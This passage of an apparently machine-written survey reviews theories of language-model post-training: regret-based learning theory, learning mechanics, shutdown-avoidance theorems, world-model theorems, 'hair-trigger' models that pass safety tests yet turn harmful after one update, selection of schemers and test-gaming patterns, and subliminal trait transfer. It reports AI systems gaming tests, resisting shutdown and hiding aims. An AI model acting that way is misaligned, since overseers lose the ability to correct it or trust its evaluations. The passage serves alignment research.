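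An overlapping team began this work within a year. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with regret, which is how far a policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. A sample is now a whole trajectory, meaning everything the agent observed and did in one attempt. They derive a version of the free-energy formula in three steps.

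1. They treat a policy's probability as falling exponentially with its regret, a standard way of turning a problem about reward into one about probability.
2. Each trajectory came from some earlier version of the policy, so they reweight it before using it to judge another. If a candidate policy is twice as likely as the earlier version to take the actions in a trajectory, that trajectory counts double. This lets them drop the requirement that all samples come from the same distribution, though the samples must still be independent.
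3. They extend Watanabe's proof to these samples and recover the same formula, with regret in place of loss:

$$F_n(U) = n\,G_n(w_0) + \lambda(U) \log n + \text{smaller terms}$$

Here $G_n(w_0)$ is the estimated regret of the best policy in the region.

The theorem requires that no trajectory the agent could produce gets more reward than the best policy's expected reward from the same starting point. This holds if the same action always has the same result and some setting of the weights gives an optimal policy. The condition fails when the best policy's reward depends on luck. For example, if the best available move is a coin flip that gives a reward of 2 or 0, the best policy's expected reward is 1, but half of its attempts get 2. A language model that writes a single answer to a mathematics problem can satisfy the condition, since each token is added to the text. An agent that searches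 the web or deals with users generally can't, and the recipes of 2026 devote a growing share of training to such tasks. Elliott and colleagues say that extending the theorem much beyond this condition will need new techniques.

Long responses cause another difficulty because small differences in token probabilities multiply. If a candidate policy gives every token in a 1,000-token response a probability just 1% higher than the version that wrote it did, the response counts about 21,000 times. A few trajectories could then dominate the estimate of regret, and the formula might become accurate only with more samples than any training run collects.

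The formula also leaves out the starting point. The prior contributes only a constant, which matters less as $n$ grows, though Elliott and colleagues concede that it can matter a great deal when $n$ is small. In post-training, the closest thing to a prior is the pretrained network, which Clay and colleagues found to determine whether RL succeeds at all.

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a small network that controls a mouse on an 11-by-11 grid and earns a reward when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese. In 40% of episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. During training, performance improved in sudden jumps separated by plateaus. At first the mouse went up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Next it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the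 average estimate of $\lambda$ was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, so complexity rose as regret fell. Late in the third phase the estimate drifted down again while behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that the network's internal structure was still changing in ways that a behavioural test would not detect.

If training had stopped in the second phase, the designers would have had a mouse that competently pursued the wrong goal. Elliott and colleagues argue that a half-trained policy, which people tend to think of as a rougher version of the final one, may be a different algorithm that persists because it is simpler. More speculatively, they extend the argument to power-seeking, which the mouse experiment doesn't test. An agent trained in many environments might learn to acquire resources in all of them, because one general strategy can be simpler than hundreds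 of tailored ones.

If an honest program and one that games the tests both pass every time, their regret is equal, and the formula predicts that training will favour the region with the lower $\lambda$, however long it continues. Unpenalised RLVR does not settle such ties, so a theory that does would be valuable. But nobody has measured $\lambda$ for the two kinds of solution in a large language model, and the worked example is no guide to real quantities. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 run used about 25,000 attempts per step and would pass the example's 117,000 in its fifth step, but the true gap in $\lambda$ between honest and dishonest coding could be 10, 10 million, or negative.

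### Learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) present five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging. They expect it to describe averages and totals, much as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule. They point out that engineers know every equation that governs training and can record every weight and gradient, so the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than hidden information.

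1. Some simplified networks can be solved exactly. A deep network with only linear layers, for example, learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later.
2. Networks often become simpler to describe in the limit of infinite size. In one kind of infinite-width limit, a network fits its data while its internal features stay frozen. In another, the features adapt to the data, as they do in practice.
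3. A few overall quantities follow simple laws. The best known are scaling laws, by which the loss falls as a power of computing power, data and model size. Another concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. When every step uses the whole dataset, sharpness typically rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and stays there, so a learning rate of 0.01 gives a sharpness near 200.
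4. Theorists can separate and explain some of the settings that engineers choose by hand.
5. Different systems turn out alike. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language models become more like those of vision models as the language models improve. The extent of the second similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

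Simon and colleagues regard singular learning theory as a search for the same kind of theory with different tools. Both programmes describe networks that learn simple structure before complex structure.

### Tuning a narrow network to train a wide one

The fourth line of evidence includes the clearest practical success. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Engineers usually find good values by trial and error, which is too expensive on the largest networks. Under the standard set-up, they also can't simply reuse values from a smaller network, because the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider (has more neurons in each layer).

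A neuron in a layer of width $N$ adds up $N$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The initial weights are random, so the contributions partly cancel and their sum grows only as $\sqrt{N}$. Training changes the weights in directions related to the inputs, so the changes reinforce each other and their sum grows as $N$. Making the network 100 times wider multiplies the first sum by 10 and the second by 100. An optimiser such as AdamW moves every weight by a similar amount, so a learning rate that suits a narrow network changes each neuron's output far too much in a wide one. Dividing the hidden layers' learning rate by the width fixes this.

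Greg Yang and Edward Hu turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. They wrote the learning rate in terms of the network's width $N$, as $\eta = \eta_0 N^{c}$, and did the same for the other settings. They then asked which exponents keep training from exploding or stalling as $N$ goes to infinity. Every workable choice led either to features that stay fixed or to features that adapt. Networks need to adapt their features, which leaves one set of exponents, known as the maximal update parametrisation or μP. Engineers can then tune $\eta_0$ on a small network and use it on a large one. In 2022 experiments with transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant as width grew under μP but kept falling under the standard set-up.

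Simon and colleagues admit that the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well. The argument is about infinitely wide networks, but the widths of real networks are far smaller than the sizes of their datasets. Researchers have only partial explanations for why the best settings stabilise at such modest widths.

Few results depend less on the training recipe than hyperparameter transfer. The derivation uses the architecture and the optimiser, so a new optimiser such as Muon needs its own exponents, but it doesn't depend on whether the training signal comes from a person, a checker or a teacher model. It also gives no information about what the network learns, since an honest assistant and a deceptive one of the same width would need much the same learning rate.

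### What learning mechanics offers on post-training

Simon and colleagues list ten open directions, including predicting the exponents of scaling laws, defining what a feature is, and explaining what makes an optimiser good. None is devoted to post-training, though under the first direction they ask whether new solvable models could be applied to RL.

Simon and colleagues accept that a first-principles account of language models will take a long time, and they put their near-term hopes in "local theories" of small parts of the system. They argue that governments will struggle to regulate the safety of a technology nobody can clearly describe, and that a theory could supply the right variables. They also hope to help mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers in that field commonly assume, for example, that a network represents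 each concept as a direction in its internal activity, and a theory of training might show when this is true. Simon and colleagues place a model's personality and goals at a third level, which they compare to psychology and describe as the farthest from their own.

One technical observation bears directly on post-training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is nearly "linearised", meaning that the network behaves as if its output were a linear function of small changes to its weights:

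$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta - \theta_0)$$

In this regime, the neural tangent kernel determines how a training step on input $x'$ affects the output on input $x$. The kernel is the inner product of the gradients at the two inputs. Theorists can use it to calculate how training on some prompts will carry over to others, which is close to what alignment researchers want to know. To explain why fine-tuning undoes safety training, Huang and colleagues similarly assumed that one example's influence on other outputs stays roughly constant.

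*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) applies the same tool to RL. It splits the kernel into parts to explain why RL can make a model more confident. The internal features for different inputs are very similar, so an update on one input strongly affects the others. The analysis led to a modified training method that first concentrates on the classifier, the part of the network that turns features into token probabilities.

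A fully linearised network keeps the features it started with. If post-training stayed in this regime, it could only recombine the features pretraining had built, which would strongly support Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects and refines existing characters. But the evidence Simon and colleagues cite is about fine-tuning, and Xiaomi's $2.6 million RL run is a much larger intervention. Linearisation is probably least reliable for large RL runs like this, which are the ones that most worry critics of the persona account.

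### The dispute over usefulness

*Quick Paper Review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the paper as an overview but disputes its title. The reviewer's first complaint is that learning mechanics has mainly led to more work in learning mechanics, which explains things people already knew. The reviewer counts hyperparameter transfer as an exception, but says engineers could have found it by experiment or from a toy model, and that the engineers they had talked to did not find academic theory useful for language models. The second complaint is that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit that network.

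Simon and colleagues had anticipated both points in the paper. On usefulness, they list scaling laws that guide how companies allocate computing power, hyperparameter transfer, new optimisers, and methods for tracing a model's output back to its training data. The list is weaker than it looks, because researchers found the scaling laws by measurement and, as they acknowledge, no theory can yet reliably predict the laws' exponents. They add that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. On learned algorithms, they propose a division of labour in which learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability is its biology. The reviewer accepts the comparison but replies that learning mechanics would then fall short of a theory of deep learning.

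Within days, the reviewer partly retracted this criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had thought of μP as one brilliant person's achievement, but on rereading the literature found that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain about how signals travel through a network before training. The field therefore had a tradition of cumulative progress, with predictions that experiments had confirmed. The reviewer's view on safety did not change. When a commenter wrote that μP seemed unlikely to lead to any safety-relevant understanding, the reviewer agreed that its main use is probably elsewhere.

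Another commenter suggested instead that if sophisticated theories of learning are so hard to connect to leading language models, the important complexity may be in the data. The reviewer asked why a theory of data should be any more useful in practice, and pointed out that generalisation also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset. Neither side has produced many results yet. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose a science of "patterning", in which developers would know which structure each change to the data will create, but it is still mostly an idea.

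In the same discussion, one commenter thought that singular learning theory had already explained why large networks generalise. A defender of the theory disagreed, claiming only that it shows why large models need not generalise badly, but expected the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent to narrow in time. A critic objected that the theory describes the limit of unlimited data, whereas generalising means guessing correctly from only a little. The defender answered that such approximations often work well at ordinary sample sizes, and that only experiments can show when they hold. The critic replied that theoretical arguments can help to settle this too, and guessed that large networks start to generalise well at sample sizes where the terms treated as small in the free-energy formula are still bigger than the other two. An experiment on post-training could resemble the mouse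 and cheese example. Researchers would give a language model a task with a known shortcut, estimate $\lambda$ for the shortcut and for the intended solution, and use the formula to predict when RL will switch the model between them. If the switch came at a very different point, or depended on the pretrained starting point, the formula would omit what matters most in post-training.

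## Theorems about agents that do not mention training

Theories of learning still have to assume something about how a network learns, but some theorems about AI agents assume less. They start from a finished agent or model and derive consequences from how it chooses, what it can achieve or which answers it gives. Their premises don't include reward models, checkers or teachers, so none of the changes in training since 2022 has made them obsolete. This generality also limits their use, because developers can't choose a training method from a result alone if it holds equally for all of them.

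### Retargetable agents and shutdown

Writers on AI risk have long argued that agents with very different goals would all resist shutdown, since an agent that is off can't achieve its goal. In 2021, Alexander Turner and others proved a version of this for agents that choose optimally and can observe the whole state of their environment. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped both requirements. They assumed that the agent is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal changes what it does.

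The smallest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The agent can go left and die, which stands in for shutdown, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose it values the three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, in one of the six possible orders, and picks the best.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | dies |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | dies |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survives |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survives |
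| 5 | 0 | 10 | survives |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | survives |

Pac-Man survives in four of the six cases because two of the three outcomes require it, although survival itself has no value in any row.

The proof is a counting argument. In either row where Pac-Man dies, swapping the values of death and the cherry gives a row where he survives, and so does swapping the values of death and the apple. The two rows where he dies therefore lead to four different rows where he survives.

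In general, let $\theta$ be the settings that determine the agent's aims, such as the values above, and let $f(B \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the agent picks an outcome from the set $B$. The decision procedure is $n$-retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if every $\theta$ that makes it favour $A$ has $n$ permitted rearrangements that make it favour $B$, and no two of the resulting settings coincide. Then, among all the rearrangements $\theta'$ of any $\theta$,

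$$\#\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') > f(A \mid \theta')\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\theta' : f(A \mid \theta') > f(B \mid \theta')\}$$

In the Pac-Man example $n$ is 2. With one shutdown outcome and 99 others, an agent that picks the best outcome avoids shutdown under 99% of the rearrangements. The theorem also applies to some agents that don't pick the best outcome. In the Pac-Man example, an agent that chooses at random survives two times in three, whatever its values. An agent that always walks into the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

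For a trained agent, $\theta$ can be the reward function, and $f$ can cover the whole process of training the agent and letting it act. The premises then don't mention the training recipe only because it is part of $f$, and whether the theorem applies can still depend on the recipe. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an older RL algorithm called DQN doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so changing the rewards can't get it to go anywhere else. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, because people value an algorithm that they can direct at many different tasks. If so, every recipe a developer would seriously consider meets the theorem's condition, and the theorem can't distinguish between them.

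The conclusion also depends on what one rearranges. Suppose that only one of the five opening moves in Montezuma's Revenge keeps the character alive. If the agent values moves for their own sake, four of the five moves it could value most would kill it. If it values final outcomes, it survives the first move under most arrangements, because surviving lets it reach many more outcomes. The same theorem therefore supports opposite predictions. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that choose by outcome more useful and more worrying, but the theorem can't show which kind a trained language model resembles. The conclusion also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If there are three distinguishable kinds of shutdown and two ways of staying on, the best outcome is a shutdown in three-fifths of the arrangements.

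### Training does not draw goals evenly

The theorem counts arrangements, and the count predicts behaviour only if training is about equally likely to produce each one. But developers choose data and rewards to make some goals more likely than others. If training produced each of the two fatal rows with probability 0.45 and each of the other four with probability 0.025, Pac-Man would die 90% of the time, even though the theorem would still be true.

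Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, accept this objection and try to repair the argument. They count only goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, an agent that has always found the coin at the end of a game level might have learned to pursue the coin or to reach the end of the level. Both goals fit its training, but they lead to different behaviour once someone moves the coin.

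The agent then enters a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. The values of the new states didn't affect its behaviour in training, so they can be rearranged without changing that behaviour. Shutdown happens only once, but the agent can revisit some other states repeatedly. If it cares enough about later rewards, swapping the values of shutdown and a state it can revisit makes it avoid shutdown. With $n$ such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals in each set of rearrangements, or 90% if $n$ is 9.

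The repair still assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that remain, and Krakovna and Kramar list this among the assumptions they'd like others to relax. The sharp break between training and the new situation is also hard to reconcile with language models. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of machines facing shutdown, so on the persona account a model would already have some disposition towards shutdown, which would depend on the character it plays.

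Turner later rejected this style of argument. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he describes both of his papers as irrelevant counting arguments and regrets the thousands of hours he spent on power-seeking theorems. One of his reasons is that he had pictured RL as producing agents that want reward. He argues that reward in modern RL mainly controls how strongly each update changes the network, and that whether the network wants reward is a separate question. The 2022 paper already included this point in a footnote.

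His other reason is that counting functions is a poor way to predict what a trained network will do. He endorses a comparison with a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, and almost every function that fits the 992 gets most of the rest wrong. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but trained networks succeed. Turner thinks a sound argument would have to compare how much of the space of weights leads to each kind of behaviour. The local learning coefficient in singular learning theory measures something close to this.

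Turner's memo also assumes a particular training recipe. He disputed that pretraining followed by light RLHF would produce a schemer, an AI that hides its real aims until it can act on them. He explicitly set aside systems that developers deliberately train as autonomous agents. By 2026 many leading recipes included such training. His doubts about counting arguments apply to any recipe, but his reassurance about chatbots doesn't automatically extend to a model that learned to work on long tasks through RL.

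*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partially defends theorems about power-seeking. It argues that these theorems are more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Whether an agent has that chance depends mostly on what access people give it and how capable it is. For a developer choosing between training methods, the theorems are at most a reason to test for shutdown resistance under every method.

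### A competent agent contains a model of its environment

Much of RL rewards an agent for results without explicitly training it to predict what its actions will do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned to predict this anyway, whatever its architecture or training.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities for what each action does. The agent can see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth $n$ is the length of the longest one. The goal and the history so far fully determine the agent's next action. The theorem also assumes that, for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's probability of success is at least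 $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Let $P$ be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. For $n > 1$, the agent's choices alone then determine an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

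The proof shows how to get the estimate by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. Someone asks it to push the door 100 times and get either at most $k$ openings or more than $k$, and its first move shows which result it is going for. A competent robot goes for "more than $k$" when $k$ is 10 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 50. It switches when $k$ is near 30, which reveals an estimated probability of about 0.3 without anyone looking inside the robot or asking it for a number.

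The bound behaves like the uncertainty in a frequency estimated from $n$ trials. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075 when the depth $n$ is 101, and 0.0075 when $n$ is 10,001. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must be accurate to about 0.02 when $n$ is 10,001. But for a rare event with $P = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the permitted error is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without knowing that an unusual accident is possible.

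Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can choose optimally even though its choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

They tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ as agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that average competence may be enough in simple environments. But a language model working on a company's computers faces vastly more states, and asking it a separate set of questions about each transition would be impractical.

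The original theorem covers only agents that see everything relevant, so it excludes agents that deal with people or remote servers. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and stochastic settings. It also proves that less general agents carry enough information to reconstruct a world model.

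Both results establish that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent plans with it. They also don't show what an agent wants, because someone else supplies the goal. A helpful agent and an equally competent saboteur would contain equally good models of the same office network.

A capable long-term agent will have a model of its environment even if its training method doesn't include an explicit one. If a safety plan depends on the agent not knowing how its surroundings respond, the developer has to limit the length of the goals it can pursue. Even then, the agent may have that knowledge, but the proof no longer shows that it must.

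### Passing every test before an update

Developers usually judge alignment by black-box testing, sending a model prompts and inspecting its answers. Most training recipes continue after these tests, and users of open-weight models often add training of their own. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) ask what such tests can establish about the model after its next update.

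They start with a set $\mathcal O$ of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input $x$ and an output $y$. One pair might be a request for a bomb recipe and a working set of instructions. A model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ is statically aligned if $f_\theta(x) \ne y$ for every pair in $\mathcal O$. For a dataset $\mathcal V$ and training loss $\mathcal L$, one gradient step of size $\alpha$ changes the weights to

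$$\theta^+_\alpha = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal L(\theta; \mathcal V)$$

The model is robustly aligned with respect to $\mathcal V$ if it still produces no forbidden output after this step, for every $\alpha \ge 0$. Under some technical conditions, the main theorem shows that for any non-empty $\mathcal O$ and $\mathcal V$, static alignment does not imply robust alignment, and no black-box test can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited queries.

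The proof uses the fact that many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. For example, a network with output $w_2 w_1 x$ returns $x$ for every input both when $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and when $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 10$, so no test of the outputs can distinguish the two settings. Suppose we train each network for one step of size 0.1 on a single example with input 1 and correct output 2, using half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. In the first network, both weights become 1.1, and the output for an input of 1 rises to 1.21. In the second, the weights become 1.1 and 10.01, and the output rises to about 11.

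Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. They split a network's last linear layer into two, $W_2 W_1$, then insert a matrix and its inverse between them. This changes the gradients without changing the outputs. With the right matrix, a single gradient step makes the network produce a chosen forbidden output on a chosen input. The formal proof covers a network with one numerical output and squared loss, where the step updates only the last two layers. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden outputs that can be concealed this way can grow linearly with the number of hidden parameters.

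The definition of robustness is very strict because it allows steps of any size, and a large enough step can ruin almost any network. In the small example, the first network would also output 11 after one step of size 2.3. The construction is more informative than the definition because it produces two models that look identical but behave differently after the same ordinary step.

The experiments used two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, that were deliberately trained to be fragile. The training loss rewarded good answers from the current weights and bad answers from the weights after one gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table gives results for the fragile Llama with a step size of 0.0001. For harmful requests, the safety column shows the share of answers that a separate model judged safe. The last column measures recall of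 facts that the model was supposed to have forgotten.

| Data for the single update | Safety (AdvBench) | Trivia accuracy | Forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.954 | 0.549 | 0.000 |
| The same Alpaca examples | 0.085 | 0.062 | 1.000 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 0.094 | 0.081 | 1.000 |
| Dolly (other instructions) | 0.223 | 0.526 | 1.000 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.923 | 0.549 | 0.000 |

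The ordinary Llama scored about the same before and after each of these updates. The fragile version's trivia accuracy fell because its hidden training had taught it to give deliberately false answers. The method failed when the step was ten times smaller, and the models either failed the initial tests or changed little. Bakman and colleagues also varied the number of trainable parameters in Llama and counted how many random sequences it could hide until an update. That count grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, as the second theorem predicts.

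Before the update, these language models don't behave exactly like their ordinary versions, so a sufficiently thorough test might expose them. Bakman and colleagues reply that an attacker could add any fixed set of test questions to the training data. They don't claim that such extreme fragility arises in normal training. The evidence therefore shows that someone could build such a model, which matters most to people who download models they didn't train.

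The result matters more for the order of training stages than for the choice of methods. If developers test a model for safety and then add a coding stage, they need to test it again. A trial update before release could help, but only with suitable data. The fragile Llama would have passed a trial with school mathematics. Developers can't use the theorem to determine whether RLVR or on-policy distillation is more likely to leave a model fragile, because it holds for every update set, however the model got its weights.

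### Motivations as a product of selection

The behavioral selection model takes the training recipe as an input. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published it in 2025 to predict an AI's motivations. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of its creators, explains the mechanism in terms of cognitive patterns, which are parts of an AI's computation that drive its actions. A pattern causes actions during training, and the consequences of those actions, such as reward, affect whether the pattern still has influence once the AI is in use. The model predicts that patterns whose actions best secure their own influence are more likely to end up in control.

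The follow-up describes three kinds of pattern that could do well.

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something else closely tied to being selected, for its own sake.
- Schemers want something else in the long term and behave well in training because this gets them into deployment with their aims intact.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower motives that happen to work in training, such as writing the expected test answers into a program or flattering the user.

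When they perform as well as possible in training, schemers, fitness-seekers and kludges all behave the same way, including cheating wherever cheating is rewarded. Evidence that a model cheats on tests is therefore weak evidence about which of the three it is. They may behave very differently after training. A schemer might disable oversight when it gets the chance, and a capable fitness-seeker might find unforeseen ways to obtain its reward. A kludge is less likely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning about means, and that several related goals share these advantages.

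### The selection model under two recipes

The predictions change with the training recipe, as an example with invented numbers (not Redwood Research's) shows. Suppose a coding model is first trained by RL on test results alone. A pattern of honestly trying to solve the user's problem passes 90% of the time. A pattern of trying to pass the tests by any means passes 95% of the time, because it also exploits a few faulty tests. If the patterns are treated as competing populations, and each round of training multiplies a pattern's share by its pass rate, a test-passing pattern that starts at 1% reaches about 13% after 50 rounds, 69% after 100 and 97% after 150.

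Selecting for behaviour that passes tests can't determine the motive behind it. If nine-tenths of that initial 1% were kludges and one-tenth were schemers, and both passed equally often, the ratio would still be nine to one after selection. To predict motives, we therefore need to estimate what the model was like before RL. Proponents of the persona account try to do this by working out which characters pretraining made likely.

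If the developers instead train the same model by on-policy distillation, the training signal depends on how likely the teacher would be to write the same text. Suppose a particular cheat is a single choice that the student makes 1% of the time. If the teacher would make it 0.1% of the time, the distillation term is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training discourages the cheat even if it passes every test. If the teacher would make it 10% of the time, the term is about +2.3, and training encourages the cheat even if it fails. Training therefore favors a pattern that predicts and copies the teacher, and no longer favors one that aims at passing tests. Adding Xiaomi's optional reward for outcomes would restore some of the pressure to pass tests.

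The two training methods can also select different motives for the same behaviour. A student model might copy its teacher's cheating without caring about test scores, and in deployment it would presumably keep doing what the teacher would have done. A scheming model could survive either method by learning to pass tests in one and to imitate the teacher in the other.

This is more useful to a developer than the three theorems. The model implies that developers using RLVR should look for tasks where cheating scores better than honest work, and that those using distillation should look at how the teachers earned their rewards. The Xiaomi coding models that gamed their tests fit the prediction for RLVR, though Xiaomi's results don't show whether those models were fitness-seekers, schemers or kludges.

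The follow-up's author thinks the selection model is quite predictive in the short to medium term but leaves out important causes. An AI might change its motives by reflecting on them, and the author suspects this could turn out to be the dominant influence. Motives could also spread between AI systems, much as human culture does, once the systems have better memory, communicate more effectively and keep learning after release. Some of an AI's motives would then form after the developer's last training stage.

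## A theorem about distillation that became more relevant

Redwood Research's selection model implies that developers who use distillation should look at how the teachers earned their rewards. A theorem from July 2025 gives them another reason to do so. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues proved it to explain why a student model in their experiments picked up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. At the time, distillation often meant training a smaller model on a larger one's text, as DeepSeek had done with R1, and such pairs don't start from the same weights. Multi-teacher distillation has since made shared starting weights common.

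### Traits passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues named the effect subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual experiment.

1. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, through fine-tuning or a system prompt.
2. The teacher answers prompts unrelated to the trait, for example by continuing a list of numbers.
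3. The researchers fine-tune a student on these prompts and answers.
4. They ask the student about the trait.

Before the third step, Cloud and colleagues filtered the data to remove explicit references to the animal, but the student still came to favour it. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student were initialised independently. It also weakened sharply when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across the responses of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, which suggests that the signal lay more in the order of the numbers than in which numbers appeared. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) has since reproduced the effect on seven new tasks.

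A smaller experiment uses no language. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated Cloud and colleagues' test on a network that classifies handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and trains only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the students correctly classified 55% of real digits on average, against about 10% by chance, though they had never trained on images of digits.

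### The proof

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and suppose training moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + d$. If $d$ is small, the teacher's output on an input $x$ changes by about $J_x d$, where $J_x$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student, still at $\theta_0$, takes one gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ to reduce half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. That step is

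$$\Delta = \alpha\, J_x^{\top} J_x\, d$$

and its inner product with the teacher's step is

$$d^{\top}\Delta = \alpha\, \lVert J_x d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, for any input. If the teacher's step was a gradient step on some loss, such as one that rewards praise of owls, the student's step also lowers that loss or, to first order, leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a network has two weights and returns $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Training raised the teacher's first weight by 0.10 and lowered its second by 0.12. The student still has the starting weights, so on the input (3, 1) the teacher's output is 0.18 higher than the student's. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student raises its weights by 0.054 and 0.018. Its second weight moves the opposite way from the teacher's, but the inner product of the two weight changes is positive, $0.1 \times 0.18^2 = 0.00324$, so overall the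 student moves in the teacher's direction.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The student starts from the weights that the teacher's change is measured from. Otherwise the gap between their outputs has other causes, and the inner product can have either sign.
- The teacher's change is small enough for the outputs to respond almost linearly.
- The student takes one small step of plain gradient descent. An optimiser such as AdamW can break the guarantee. Its first step in the example would move both weights by the same amount, and if that were 0.01, the inner product would be −0.0002.

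The theorem also guarantees only a direction for the student's update, not its size. If the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on the training inputs, $J_x d$ is zero and the student learns nothing about the change.

### The same argument for on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the loss is the reverse KL, but the local argument still holds. Let $g$ be the gradient, at $\theta_0$, of the log-probability of a token that the student has just written. The log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's is then about $d^{\top}g$. Training multiplies $g$ by this log-ratio, so the student's step is $\alpha\,(d^{\top}g)\,g$, and

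$$d^{\top}\Delta = \alpha\,(d^{\top}g)^2 \ge 0$$

Squaring removes the sign, so it doesn't matter whether the teacher assigns the token a higher or lower probability than the student does. DeepSeek's version averages these squares over the whole vocabulary. The forward KL has the same leading term, so the argument applies to it too.

In *MOPD*, the paper on Xiaomi's method, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) clip large log-ratios, which doesn't change their sign. They also test a version that uses only the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, with a correction that makes the loss lowest when student and teacher agree on those tokens. The correction preserves the squares. Without it, truncation would add a term that could point in any direction, as Xiaomi's optional outcome reward can. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model distilled from seven specialist teachers without outcome rewards or the reference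 penalty, so the teachers' probabilities are the only training signal.

### Which models share a starting point

Ma and colleagues say they trained MiMo-V2-Flash by starting both the student and the RL-trained specialists from the same SFT checkpoint. In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, a different SFT model can also serve as a teacher, so the condition of a shared starting point may not hold for every teacher.

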